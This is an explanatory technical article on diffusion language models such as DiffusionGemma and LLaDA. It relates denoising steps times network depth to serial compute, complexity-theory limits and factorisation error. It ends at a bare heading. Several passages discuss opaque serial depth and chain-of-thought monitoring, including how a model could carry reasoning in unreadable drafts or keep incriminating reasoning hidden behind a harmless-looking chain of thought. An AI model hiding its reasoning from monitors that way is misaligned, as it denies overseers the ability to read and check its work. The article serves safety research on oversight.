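# Denoising steps times network depth as the serial compute budget of diffusion language models

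## How diffusion language models write text, and how their serial compute is counted

A diffusion language model drafts a whole block of text at once and then improves it over several rounds. Most language models in use today instead write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Diffusion models interest developers mainly because they are fast. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, whose weights anyone can download, produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

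Diffusion language models are faster because they run the neural network fewer times for the same amount of text. But each run can build on the results of earlier runs, so a model that makes fewer runs has less room for calculations that depend on one another. This may hardly matter for ordinary prose, but it might matter for a long proof or a plan with many dependent parts. It also matters for AI safety, because overseers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. A model with little room for unwritten calculation may have to write more of it out, or it may do worse.

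### Tokens, layers and writing from left to right

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 262,000 entries in DiffusionGemma. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information across positions in the text, then transforms the result at every position. A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, because it needs that layer's output. One pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it ends with the network assigning a probability to every entry in the vocabulary.

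An autoregressive model chooses one token per forward pass, appends it to the text and runs the next pass on the longer text. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes this as breaking a difficult generation task into easier sequential steps that all share the same task of predicting a token from the tokens before it. An answer of 256 tokens therefore takes 256 passes, and each pass after the first has to wait for the previous pass's token. This is wasteful when a server has only a few requests to handle because, as the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* explains, the chip then spends far more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them.

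### Denoising one canvas

During training, a diffusion language model learns to predict the original text from a copy that has been corrupted to a random degree. To generate text, the model starts with a fully corrupted block of positions, called the canvas, and repairs it into new text. Each denoising step consists of one pass of the network over the canvas and the update that follows.

Masked diffusion damages text by replacing tokens with blanks. A well-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). During training, each token is blanked with probability t, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn anew for each text, and the network predicts the missing tokens. When the model writes, t falls from 1 to 0. To move from noise level t to a lower level s, the model predicts all the blank positions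 at once, then blanks a fraction s/t of those predictions again.

A model might fill eight blank positions in four equal steps to produce "The train leaves at noon from platform two", with one token per word. The noise level falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. At the first step the model predicts all eight words, keeps two and blanks the other six. At the second it predicts those six and blanks two thirds of them, which leaves four blanks. It keeps two more words at each of the remaining steps. In theory the model should choose which words to keep at random, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to keep the predictions in which the model had most confidence. The model might then keep "The" and "at" early, and "noon" and "two" only once there is more text around them.

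In the plain form of masked diffusion, a filled position never changes, so an early mistake is permanent and stays in the context for every later prediction. *LLaDA-V* (2025), which extends LLaDA to images, gives the rule for a step from t to s: filled positions keep their tokens, and each blank stays blank with probability s/t and otherwise receives a predicted token.

DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion, which starts from random tokens instead of blanks. It first fills a canvas of 256 positions with tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. At each step the network reads the canvas and the text before it, produces probabilities for every position and samples a candidate token for each. The program that runs the model then ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It accepts candidates, starting with the most certain position, until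 their combined entropy reaches a small limit, and fills the remaining positions with new random tokens for the next step.

Later steps can replace tokens that were already accepted. For example, if "noon" is in the canvas after the third step and the surrounding words turn out to describe a night train, a later step can change it to "midnight". The process ends when the average entropy is very low and the most likely text has stayed the same for two steps in a row, or when it reaches a cap of 48 steps. The report gives an average of about 12 steps, with fewer for code than for natural language and more for hard programming problems than for easy ones.

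DiffusionGemma also uses self-conditioning, which passes not only tokens but also the network's predictions from one step to the next, as continuous vectors. Each vector is a blend of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The second most likely token at a position can therefore still affect the next step, even though it does not appear on the canvas.

In both kinds of diffusion, the model samples each position in a step without conditioning on the tokens it is sampling at the others, so tokens that depend on each other can clash. This is called factorisation error, and it gets worse with fewer steps. For example, a masked model that fills a 256-token canvas in equal steps fills five or six positions at a time with 48 steps, but about 21 with 12 steps.

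DiffusionGemma writes text longer than one canvas by filling several in order. When it finishes a canvas, it freezes the tokens, runs one extra pass to encode them as context, and starts a new canvas of random tokens to their right. LLaDA can similarly divide its output into blocks and complete them from left to right. The network attends in both directions within a canvas, so a later word can influence an earlier one, but only if both are in the same canvas. Across canvases, DiffusionGemma is therefore like an autoregressive model that writes 256 tokens at a time.

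### Counting the layers in sequence

More hardware can speed up work that divides into independent parts, but not a calculation in which each part needs the result of the one before. According to *Perfect diffusion is TC0*, only a processor with a faster clock would speed up that kind of calculation. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of an arithmetic expression that takes eleven steps when a model writes one result at a time, but three when it computes independent sub-expressions together. Those three steps must happen in order even with unlimited parallelism.

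Total serial depth measures how long such an ordered chain can become in a given model. For a diffusion model it is the number of denoising steps times the number of layers, added up over all canvases. If the network has L layers and spends N₁ steps on the first canvas, N₂ on the second and so on up to canvas K, then

total serial depth = L × (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_K).

The DiffusionGemma report calls the sum in brackets total denoising steps and treats it as the main driver of how long a user waits. The sum is multiplied by L because the top layer's output at one step shapes the canvas that the bottom layer reads at the next. Svete and Sabharwal therefore compare denoising with a looped transformer, a network that sends its data through the same block of layers repeatedly. The Alignment Forum post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* draws the same comparison.

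An illustrative 30-layer network needs 256 passes to write 256 tokens one at a time, so its longest chain is 256 × 30 = 7,680 layer applications. If it writes them as a single canvas in 48 denoising steps, the longest chain is 48 × 30 = 1,440. With 12 steps it is 360, less than a twentieth of the autoregressive chain. Writing 1,024 tokens as four canvases of 12 steps each gives a chain of 4 × 360 = 1,440, plus at most 30 for each of the three encoding passes between canvases. An autoregressive model of the same depth needs 30,720 layer applications in sequence for the same text.

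The diffusion model in the example does twelve times as much arithmetic as an autoregressive model that stores its earlier results, though most of it runs in parallel. The diffusion model recomputes all 256 positions at every step, so 12 steps through 30 layers require 12 × 256 × 30 = 92,160 updates of a single position by a single layer. The autoregressive model makes 256 × 30 = 7,680 such updates for new tokens.

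Steps times layers is an upper limit on dependent computation, and a model may use much less. Many of an autoregressive model's 256 passes produce just a comma or the second half of a word. In masked diffusion, Svete and Sabharwal point out, steps pass information to each other only through the text, so intermediate results need space in the text if later steps are to use them. A layer is also an imprecise unit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, ask whether a normalisation operation should count as a separate layer, and they replace layers with a formal measure, circuit depth. The layer count is good enough for comparing 12 steps with 48 in the same network.

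### Depth between readable states

For oversight, the length of the whole chain of computation matters less than the length of the stretches nobody can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through the computation that avoids every interpretable bottleneck. An interpretable bottleneck is a point where all the information has to pass in readable form, and the standard example is an ordinary written token.

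An autoregressive model produces a readable token at the end of each pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, no matter how long the answer is. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which proposes how AI companies could report this quantity, therefore treats a standard transformer's opaque depth as proportional to its number of layers. Redwood Research also says that in recent years developers have lengthened the total chain of serial computation by having models write more reasoning, but have hardly made the networks deeper.

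For a diffusion model the count turns on whether the half-finished canvas is readable. If people can understand what passes between steps, the opaque stretch is again about one pass. If they cannot, it covers all the steps of a canvas and ends only at the finished text. The illustrative 30-layer network gives these figures for 256 tokens:

| Way of writing | Total serial depth | Opaque depth, drafts readable | Opaque depth, drafts unreadable |
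|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7,680 | 30 | 30 (no drafts) |
| One canvas, 48 steps | 1,440 | 30 | 1,440 |
| One canvas, 12 steps | 360 | 30 | 360 |

With 12 steps and unreadable drafts, the diffusion model has about one twenty-first of the autoregressive model's total depth but twelve times its opaque depth. Cutting steps from 48 to 12 reduces total depth by three quarters whether or not the drafts were readable, but it reduces opaque depth only if they were unreadable.

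Adding canvases increases total depth but not opaque depth, because every finished canvas is ordinary text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to combine high serial depth with low opaque serial depth. A diffusion model that writes many canvases with few steps in each would come closer to this than one that writes everything in a single long denoising run. Whether a real model's drafts count as readable is an empirical question. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the matching autoregressive model if the drafts don't count as readable, and 1.1 times if they do.

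### Why a shallow model might have to write its reasoning down

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for expecting a link between depth and visible reasoning. Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They argue that hard tasks require working memory to store intermediate results and work on them further. In a transformer that writes token by token, information moves upward through the layers and forward through the text, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token the model has written. A long enough chain of dependent reasoning must therefore pass through the text at some point. They conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working ...", and that by default people can understand what the chain of thought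 says.

The necessity argument claims that something must pass through the text and that people can read it. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second depends on training, because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could come to use tokens with meanings nobody can decode, and that the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning.

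They distinguish this necessity from propensity, the tendency of models to reason aloud even when they do not need to. Their examples of useful monitoring do not show how much of it is due to each. The difference matters for diffusion models because a change in training, such as a penalty on long answers, can remove a habit of writing out reasoning but would not remove a real shortage of serial depth.

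Diffusion gives information a second route from late layers back to early ones. Between denoising steps, the network's output returns to its input through the canvas and, in DiffusionGemma, also through the self-conditioning vectors. An intermediate result can appear in a draft, shape the rest of the text and disappear before the canvas is finished. Reasoning within one canvas therefore does not have to appear in the final text, at least up to the depth that the steps allow. The necessity argument applies again between canvases, because only finished text is carried forward.

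### What could happen when developers cut steps

Cutting denoising steps reduces the serial computation a model can do without writing it down, so the model may write out more of its reasoning. If 12 steps are too few for a long derivation, the model can spread the derivation over many canvases. The illustrative network would need between 21 and 22 canvases of 12 steps, about 5,500 tokens, to match the 7,680 sequential layer applications that an autoregressive model performs in 256 tokens. A model that responded this way should write longer or more explicit reasoning as its steps decrease, and should fail on the same tasks when it has no space to write. It will respond this way only if it has learned, from its training data or from rewards, that writing more helps.

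Otherwise the cut may worsen results on hard tasks. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion with a fixed number of steps is no more powerful than a standard transformer, so it must fail on some problems once they are large enough. But a lower test score is poor evidence of too little depth, because cutting steps also forces the model to sample more tokens independently at each step. The resulting factorisation error could spoil an answer even when the network had enough depth to work it out. Losses only on tasks with long chains of dependent computations would suggest too little serial depth, while garbled phrasing on easy tasks would suggest a sampling problem.

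Training may also compensate for a cut in steps. In step distillation, developers train a model to produce in a few steps the output that used to take many. The DiffusionGemma report says that after the first stage of training, a cap of 48 steps made the model fall into repetitive loops partway through its reasoning. After a second stage that combined distillation with reinforcement learning, the model reasoned coherently under the same cap. The recovery has at least two possible explanations. The network may have learned to do in one pass what used to take several, or the extra passes may have mostly coordinated words and contained little dependent reasoning.

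## What mathematical proofs say about few denoising steps

Cutting denoising steps reduces the serial computation available and increases factorisation error. Theorists have studied these two effects separately. Proofs about serial computation use circuit complexity theory to show which problems a network can solve in a given number of steps. Proofs about factorisation error use probability theory to show how often incompatible tokens spoil a text.

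### Circuits as a measure of parallel work

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into an answer, such as yes or no. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can run at the same time, but each level needs outputs from the level below it, so circuit depth corresponds to serial depth.

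A single circuit handles inputs of one length only, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n. They let the size grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and ask how much depth a problem then needs. The answers sort problems into classes:

| Class | Depth for inputs of length n | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Are any two neighbouring bits both 1? |
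| TC⁰ | Constant | The same, plus gates that count their inputs | Are most of the bits 1? |
| NC¹ | Proportional to log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | What is the value of a nested true-or-false expression? |
| NC | Proportional to some fixed power of log n | The same as NC¹ | Any problem that parallel hardware can speed up greatly |
| P | Any depth that polynomial size allows | The same as NC¹ | What does a given circuit output? |

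Each class contains the ones above it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, because no AC⁰ family can tell whether the number of 1s in a long string is odd. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and that NC is smaller than P, but nobody has proved either, and several of the theorems below assume one or the other.

One pass of a transformer belongs near the top of this table because a circuit of constant depth can compute it. Such a circuit can do each layer's multiplications, additions and comparisons for every position at once, and the number of layers stays the same however long the prompt is. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results that place a pass in TC⁰ if the precision of the network's numbers can grow with log n, and in AC⁰ if the precision is fixed. Precision matters because a fixed number of digits cannot hold a total that keeps growing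 with the input.

Writing text lets a transformer solve problems outside these classes, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass. An autoregressive model that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning is still in TC⁰, but one that writes polynomially many can solve every problem in P. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the network, whose depth is fixed, from the way people run it, which can add as many passes as the problem needs.

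These theorems describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Twelve steps and 48 steps are both constants, so theorems about circuit classes don't distinguish between them. A 30-layer network might still solve every instance of a problem that fits on its canvas. The theorems can still show which tasks need more steps as they get larger, and what a model can use in place of steps.

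### What masked diffusion can compute in a given number of steps

Svete and Sabharwal analyse an idealised masked diffusion model in which one transformer, the planner, picks the positions to fill at each step and another, the predictor, picks the tokens. They show that a single network can do both jobs if it fills the positions where it is most confident. The planner may reopen filled positions, which plain masked diffusion does not allow. A model without this ability can do the same work if it has extra positions to write in.

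They compare this model with a padded looped transformer, a looped transformer that also has blank extra positions to use as scratch space. A looped transformer with T loops and P blanks can do anything that a masked model can do in T steps with P output positions. The reverse also holds, but the masked model then needs (N + P) × D positions, where N is the length of the prompt and D is the length of the vectors inside the looped transformer. It needs the extra room because a loop passes on a whole vector for each position, while a denoising step passes on only one token. For example, a masked model would need 356,000 positions to imitate a looped transformer with a 100-token prompt, 256 blanks and vectors of 1,000 numbers. (The proof gives the looped transformer the same kind of random noise that a diffusion model uses when it samples.)

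This equivalence carries known results about looped transformers over to masked diffusion. If the output space can grow as any fixed power of N, the number of steps determines what the model can solve:

| Denoising steps | Problems the idealised model can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant | Exactly AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log N | AC¹, which contains NC¹ |
| Proportional to any fixed power of log N | NC, as the power grows |
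| Any fixed power of N | P |

AC¹ is like AC⁰ except that the depth can grow with log N. The first row is the limit, mentioned in the previous section, on a fixed number of steps.

Masked diffusion can also imitate chain of thought by filling in one token per step. Imitating a T-token chain after an N-token prompt takes T steps and T + (N + T)² positions, so a 1,000-token chain after a 100-token prompt takes 1,000 steps and about 1.2 million positions. Most of those positions are used to make a network with bidirectional attention behave like one with left-to-right attention, so a masked model that already has left-to-right attention would not need them. It would still take T steps, because it also fills in one token per step.

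An autoregressive model also needs a lot of computation to imitate a diffusion model. It has to write out the canvas again after every denoising step, and it needs more tokens to make up for attending only to earlier text. Svete and Sabharwal's bound is L × T × (N + P) tokens for a network with L layers, T denoising steps and N + P positions. For 30 layers, 12 steps and 356 positions, that is 128,160 tokens.

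Masked diffusion saves steps on problems that split into parts. Svete and Sabharwal prove that it can recognise any regular language in about log N steps with N output positions. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading from left to right. Some of these languages are as hard as anything in NC¹, while an autoregressive model that writes only log N tokens can only solve problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, masked diffusion can therefore solve some problems in log N passes that chain of thought cannot solve in the same number of passes. Svete and Sabharwal call this the sequentiality bottleneck of chain of thought. An autoregressive model that can write N tokens also solves these problems, but more slowly.

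These theorems favor the model by assuming that the planner and predictor work perfectly and that the tokens' position labels supply division results and remainders the network could not compute. They therefore show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. Svete and Sabharwal expect transformers to have trouble learning the planning that their constructions use.

### Eight permutations in three rounds

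Tracking shuffled objects is a standard example of a problem that looks sequential but isn't. Suppose someone shuffles a row of five cups eight times. Each shuffle has a five-digit code that lists the new places of the cups in places 1 to 5. The code 21345 swaps the first two cups and leaves the others where they are. The code 23451 moves the last cup to the front and every other cup one place to the right.

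A person would probably follow the shuffles in order, which takes seven combinations, each waiting for the one before. But any two neighbouring shuffles combine into a single shuffle, and nobody needs to know where the cups are at that point to work it out. The eight shuffles can therefore be combined in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two:

| Round | Shuffles on the canvas after the round |
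|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 23451, 21345, 12435, 23451 |
| 1 | 31245, 12534, 13452, 23541 |
| 2 | 51234, 25413 |
| 3 | 32541 |

The first digit of the final code means that the cup starting in place 1 ends in place 3. Tracking that cup through the eight shuffles confirms this, as it lands in places 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

Pairwise combination still takes seven operations, but they fit into three successive rounds (four, then two, then one). Five cups have 120 arrangements, so each operation is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which a network of fixed depth can hold. Doubling the number of shuffles adds just one round. Liu and colleagues use the same problem to argue that no way of multiplying these permutations is better than a binary tree, and that a network with a constant number of layers would in effect have to memorise the product of every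 possible sequence to solve the problem in a single pass.

A masked diffusion model could combine results in pairs, doing one round per denoising step and writing the new results into blank positions. Eight shuffles would then need seven positions, and 256 shuffles would need 255 positions and eight steps. A 256-position canvas would therefore fill up before a 12-step model used all its steps. Cutting the number of steps from 48 to 12 need not hurt performance on this kind of problem, provided the model has learned to combine results this way.

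### A chain with no known shortcut

Pairwise combination works for the cups because two shuffles make another shuffle, which is no harder to write down than either of them. Many step-by-step processes lack this property. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. The new value of a cell depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours: it is 0 if the three read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Starting from a single 1 at the right-hand end, with zeros beyond both edges, the first four updates are:

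00000001 → 00000011 → 00000111 → 00001101 → 00011111

A parallel machine can easily update every cell in a row at once. Combining several rows into one step is harder because the lookup table grows exponentially with the number of rows. A rule that jumps ahead two rows depends on five cells and needs a table of 32 entries. Jumping ahead ten rows takes 21 cells and about 2.1 million entries, and jumping ahead 100 rows would take 2²⁰¹ entries. Combining cup shuffles doesn't cause this growth, because any sequence of them is equivalent to one of only 120 possible shuffles.

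Rule 110 can imitate any computer program. Assuming that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, Liu and colleagues conclude that predicting a distant row requires going through the rows in between. Evaluating a given logic circuit, where each gate may need the output of an earlier one, is hard in the same way. Svete and Sabharwal argue that masked diffusion's parallelism would also not help in general with linear programming or with checking whether a string follows a given grammar. They expect autoregressive models, which can reuse stored results, to solve such problems more efficiently.

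Cutting steps does much more harm on these problems. If one pass of a network can compute r rows of Rule 110, then 48 steps reach row 48r and 12 steps reach only row 12r. A chain of 256 dependent operations fits into 12 steps only if each pass can do at least 22 of them.

These are worst-case results, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Most instances in practice may have shortcuts, or an approximate answer may be good enough. Liu and colleagues also argue that mathematical question answering is probably inherently serial, because solving a school problem resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit. That may be true of arbitrarily large problems, but a typical school problem contains only a few dependent operations, and a 12-step model may have plenty of depth for it.

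### When extra steps add no serial power

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to contradict all of this. If a diffusion model whose single pass is in TC⁰ can solve a problem with high probability, even with infinitely many steps, then the problem is itself in TC⁰. They conclude that diffusion adds only a constant amount of serial computation.

The theorem is about models that add Gaussian noise to continuous values and learn a score function, which gives the direction from a noisy value back towards likely clean ones. The proof starts from a known bound on the gap between the model's output and the correct distribution after T steps:

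error ≤ c × [ d × (log T)³ / T + ε × √(log T) ]

Here c is a constant, ε measures how far the network's score function is from the true one, and d is the intrinsic dimension of the set of correct outputs, roughly the number of independent ways a correct output can vary. If d stays the same for longer inputs and ε is small, some fixed number of steps T brings the error below one half for every input length. A fixed number of constant-depth passes still has constant depth. Liu and colleagues then remove the randomness by running many copies of the model in parallel, each with its own fixed random seed, and taking a majority vote, which gives a constant-depth circuit that solves the problem. Any steps beyond T only make the sampling more accurate.

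The proof requires the network to match its training target well. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* shows that this requirement matters by constructing a "bad" diffusion model that ignores the target and can carry out any sequential computation. The proof also requires d to stay bounded, and d may grow if the output contains a long derivation as well as an answer. Liu and colleagues note that if d grows, the proof no longer applies, but this does not show that diffusion can solve serial problems.

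Svete and Sabharwal prove a similar limit for masked diffusion. If the model fills positions in random order and predicts every conditional probability perfectly, it cannot solve problems outside AC⁰, however many steps it takes. It may fill the answer's position first, before writing any intermediate results. To predict perfectly in that case, it must compute the answer from the prompt in a single pass. The Gaussian case is much the same, because a network with a perfect score function could recover a unique answer from almost pure noise.

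The two papers therefore agree once we compare their assumptions. Svete and Sabharwal's more powerful model does not have to predict every position well at every step. Its planner fills in the easy parts first and leaves the answer until enough intermediate results are in place. Extra steps add serial power only when a single pass cannot produce the answer and the model uses its canvas to work towards it.

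Real masked models fall in between. Training on randomly blanked text pushes the network towards perfect prediction in any order, but a network of fixed depth cannot reach that target on a problem that needs a long calculation, so the limiting theorems don't apply. Models such as LLaDA also fill the most confident positions first, which breaks the assumption of random order. Useful serial computation is therefore possible, but the proofs don't guarantee that a trained model will do any.

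*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) gives another positive result, arguing that diffusion models over continuous vectors can reach TC¹, the version of TC⁰ whose depth grows with log n, as looped transformers can. Like Svete and Sabharwal's theorems, this result concerns what a network could compute with suitable weights. It is compatible with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which limits models that already match their training target.

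### Small canvases and rewriting

Zhou and colleagues study masked models that write in blocks of fixed size, as many current systems do. They prove that such a model stays in TC⁰ even if it takes a number of steps proportional to log n. Svete and Sabharwal's masked model reaches NC¹ in the same number of steps because the two models have different amounts of space.

The proof relies on counting a block's possible histories, which are the sequences of states it could pass through during denoising. A block of fixed size has a fixed number of possible states, say ten, so three steps allow 1,000 histories and log₁₀ n steps allow n. A circuit can check all the histories at once, and all the steps within each history at once, by comparing each step with what the network would have done from the state before it. Exactly one history passes every check, and the circuit outputs the result of that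 history. This method fails if the block grows with the input, because the number of possible histories then grows exponentially.

The theorem puts no useful limit on a real canvas, because a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens gives more than 10¹³⁰⁰ ways to fill 256 positions, and no circuit could list them all. But it does support the point of the shuffled cups example, that only if the canvas has room for many intermediate results can parallel steps achieve more than a few tokens of chain of thought can.

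Zhou and colleagues also prove that uniform diffusion can solve every problem in NC¹ with a constant-size workspace. Their construction relies on Barrington's theorem, which turns any NC¹ problem into a long list of permutations of five objects. The model stores the current permutation in a single token and rewrites that token once for each item on the list. The input that indicates the current step to the network also contains the next instruction.

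Zhou and colleagues present this as evidence that rewriting makes a model more expressive. But the two theorems give the masked model about log n steps and the uniform model polynomially many. An autoregressive model that writes polynomially many tokens can solve all of P, which contains NC¹. The construction shows that rewriting saves space, since one token replaces a long written chain. It gives no reason to think that a uniform model can compute more than a masked model when both take few steps.

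Their system, LED, adds a rewritable draft to masked diffusion. The network revises the draft over several lookahead passes before committing any tokens. These passes depend on one another, so they count toward total serial depth even though they fill no positions permanently.

### Factorisation error in two tokens

Factorisation error, unlike a shortage of depth, can arise even when there is nothing to calculate.

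Suppose that a prompt asks for the name of a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and that the right distribution is "Marie Curie" half the time and "Niels Bohr" half the time. The model fills the two positions in one step. Its probabilities for each position are correct: "Marie" and "Niels" have one half each in the first, and "Curie" and "Bohr" have one half each in the second. Because it samples the positions independently, it multiplies these probabilities:

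| Output | Correct probability | Probability when sampled in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Niels Bohr | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Marie Bohr | 0 | 1/4 |
| Niels Curie | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the outputs name someone who doesn't exist. Two steps avoid this, because the model chooses "Marie" first and then gives "Curie" a probability of 1.

In general, the correct probability of a pair of tokens is p(a) × p(b given a), but sampling both in one step replaces it with p(a) × p(b). The standard measure of the distance between these two distributions is the tokens' mutual information, which is how much one token reveals about the other. Here it is exactly one bit, because the first name determines which of two equally likely surnames follows. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) extends the idea to whole texts. With a suitable schedule of T steps, the error is proportional to 1/T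 times the total mutual information between each token and the rest of the text. Imperfect training adds error that more steps cannot remove.

Always taking the most likely token can still produce mismatched tokens when several are chosen in the same step. If the correct distribution were 40% "Marie Curie", 30% "Niels Bohr" and 30% "Aage Bohr", the most likely first name would be "Marie" and the most likely surname "Bohr", giving "Marie Bohr", which has zero probability.

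A deeper network would make exactly the same mistakes, because the probabilities for each position are already correct and more computation can't improve them. The mistakes occur because the model can't use one choice when making the next. The extra denoising step helps by making this possible, and the computation it adds doesn't contribute to the improvement.

### How many steps fluency and correctness need

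*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves how factorisation error grows with text length. It assumes that the network has learned every token's probability almost perfectly, so its theorems concern sampling rather than a lack of depth. The paper measures error in two ways. Token error rate is based on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text token by token. Sequence error rate is the probability that the whole output is impossible in the target language, so a single bad token counts as a failure.

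The positive result applies to n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. To get within a small margin ε of the best token error rate, masked diffusion needs a number of steps proportional to (n − 1)/εⁿ. This number does not depend on the length of the text, so a long enough text takes far fewer steps than one per token. But the number can still be large. With n = 3 and ε = 0.1, the expression equals 2,000, before any constant factor.

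Sequence error is harder to reduce. Feng and colleagues construct a language with only 16 symbols, produced by a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol from each. They prove that for some constant C, a model that takes C × L steps to write L tokens still gets more than half of its sequences wrong, however it divides the tokens among the steps. The number of steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to length. Enough steps do reduce the error, but only if the network's learning error per token shrinks as texts get longer.

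The two results are consistent because a low error rate per token can still produce a high error rate per sequence. If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, perplexity barely changes, but a 1,000-token sequence has about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. In Feng and colleagues' tests on artificial languages, about 64 steps gave nearly the perplexity of an autoregressive model, while some sequence errors remained even at 2,048 steps.

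Perplexity can level off long before whole sequences are correct, so a plateau is weak evidence that later denoising steps do no useful work. This weakens one piece of evidence for the serial scaling argument. Liu and colleagues infer that diffusion does little serial computation from its rapid convergence, citing an early diffusion language model that had similar perplexity with 32 steps and with 1,024.

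Feng and colleagues' lower bound applies only to models that choose positions at random, and a planner that avoids filling closely linked positions together could do better. The bound also requires a language with randomness, where a model has many acceptable sequences to choose from and must keep its choices consistent.

### When the prompt determines the output

Many tests of reasoning have only one correct answer per question, and an ideal predictor then has no factorisation error. Take the prompt "17 × 24 =", with one token per digit. The answer is 408, so an ideal predictor gives a probability of 1 to "4" in the first position, "0" in the second and "8" in the third. The product of these probabilities is 1, which is also the correct probability of the whole answer, so the predictor can fill all three positions in one step without introducing any error.

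The same holds for any output that is a fixed function of the prompt. If y = f(x), each token of y has only one possible value given x, so the tokens have no mutual information once x is known. When the bound from *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* is applied to a single prompt, the term that shrinks with more steps is therefore zero, and only the training error remains. If a model fails on such a task with few steps, its predictions must not have been ideal. Either the network had too little serial computation to work out f, or it had enough but training did not teach it how.

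The resulting mistakes can look like factorisation error, though their cause is different. Suppose that one pass of the network doesn't resolve a carry in the multiplication and leaves 408 and 398 equally likely. Sampling each digit independently then produces 498 or 308 half the time, which mixes digits from two candidate answers just as "Marie Bohr" mixes two names. A deeper or better trained network would prevent these mixed answers by removing the uncertainty about 408, but it would still be uncertain which of the two physicists to name.

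A problem with one correct answer can still have many valid derivations, and a model that writes out its reasoning can choose among them. If it fills several positions at once, it might call the unknown x in one line and y in the next. Such a failure could come entirely from sampling, so a test meant to isolate a shortage of depth needs a task in which the prompt fixes every token the model has to write.

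## How much hidden serial computation each design allows

Complexity classes do not distinguish 12 denoising steps from 48, so researchers compare step counts in a particular network by counting the operations on the longest path between two readable states.

### Counting gates instead of layers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the computation between a prompt and its answer as a single circuit. If a model runs its network 12 times, the circuit contains 12 copies of the network, each feeding its output to the next. Every operation is built from gates of depth 1. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. It can also apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number.

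Operations with more inputs need several levels of gates. A circuit can add n numbers in log₂ n levels, rounded up, by combining them in pairs like the cup shuffles in the previous section.

The researchers then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which always include the prompt and the final text. They trace every path back from each marked point until it reaches another. The opaque serial depth is the number of gates on the longest of these paths.

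The worked example is a small network with one input, one output, and two hidden layers of four units each. Each hidden unit's last step is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
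| Output | Multiply by weights (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Width has little effect on the total. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, the sums would take ten levels instead of two, and the network's depth would be 25.

Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits of unreasonable size, because a big enough table could list the answer to every possible input. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so they count the gates in a circuit they already have and report an upper bound.

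Such a bound can be very loose. Once its weights are fixed, the small network computes a piecewise linear function of its single input, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate. Its depth under the definition is therefore 1, although the count gives 9.

Real language models have far too many inputs for this shortcut. At the longest context, the hand calculation gives a bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, an earlier Google model with 26 layers, and 11,662 for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that calculates the bound in seconds. Its results for these models are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some simplifications, such as including a constant in a sum instead of adding it afterwards. The published figures for DiffusionGemma come from this program.

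### What DiffusionGemma adds to Gemma 4

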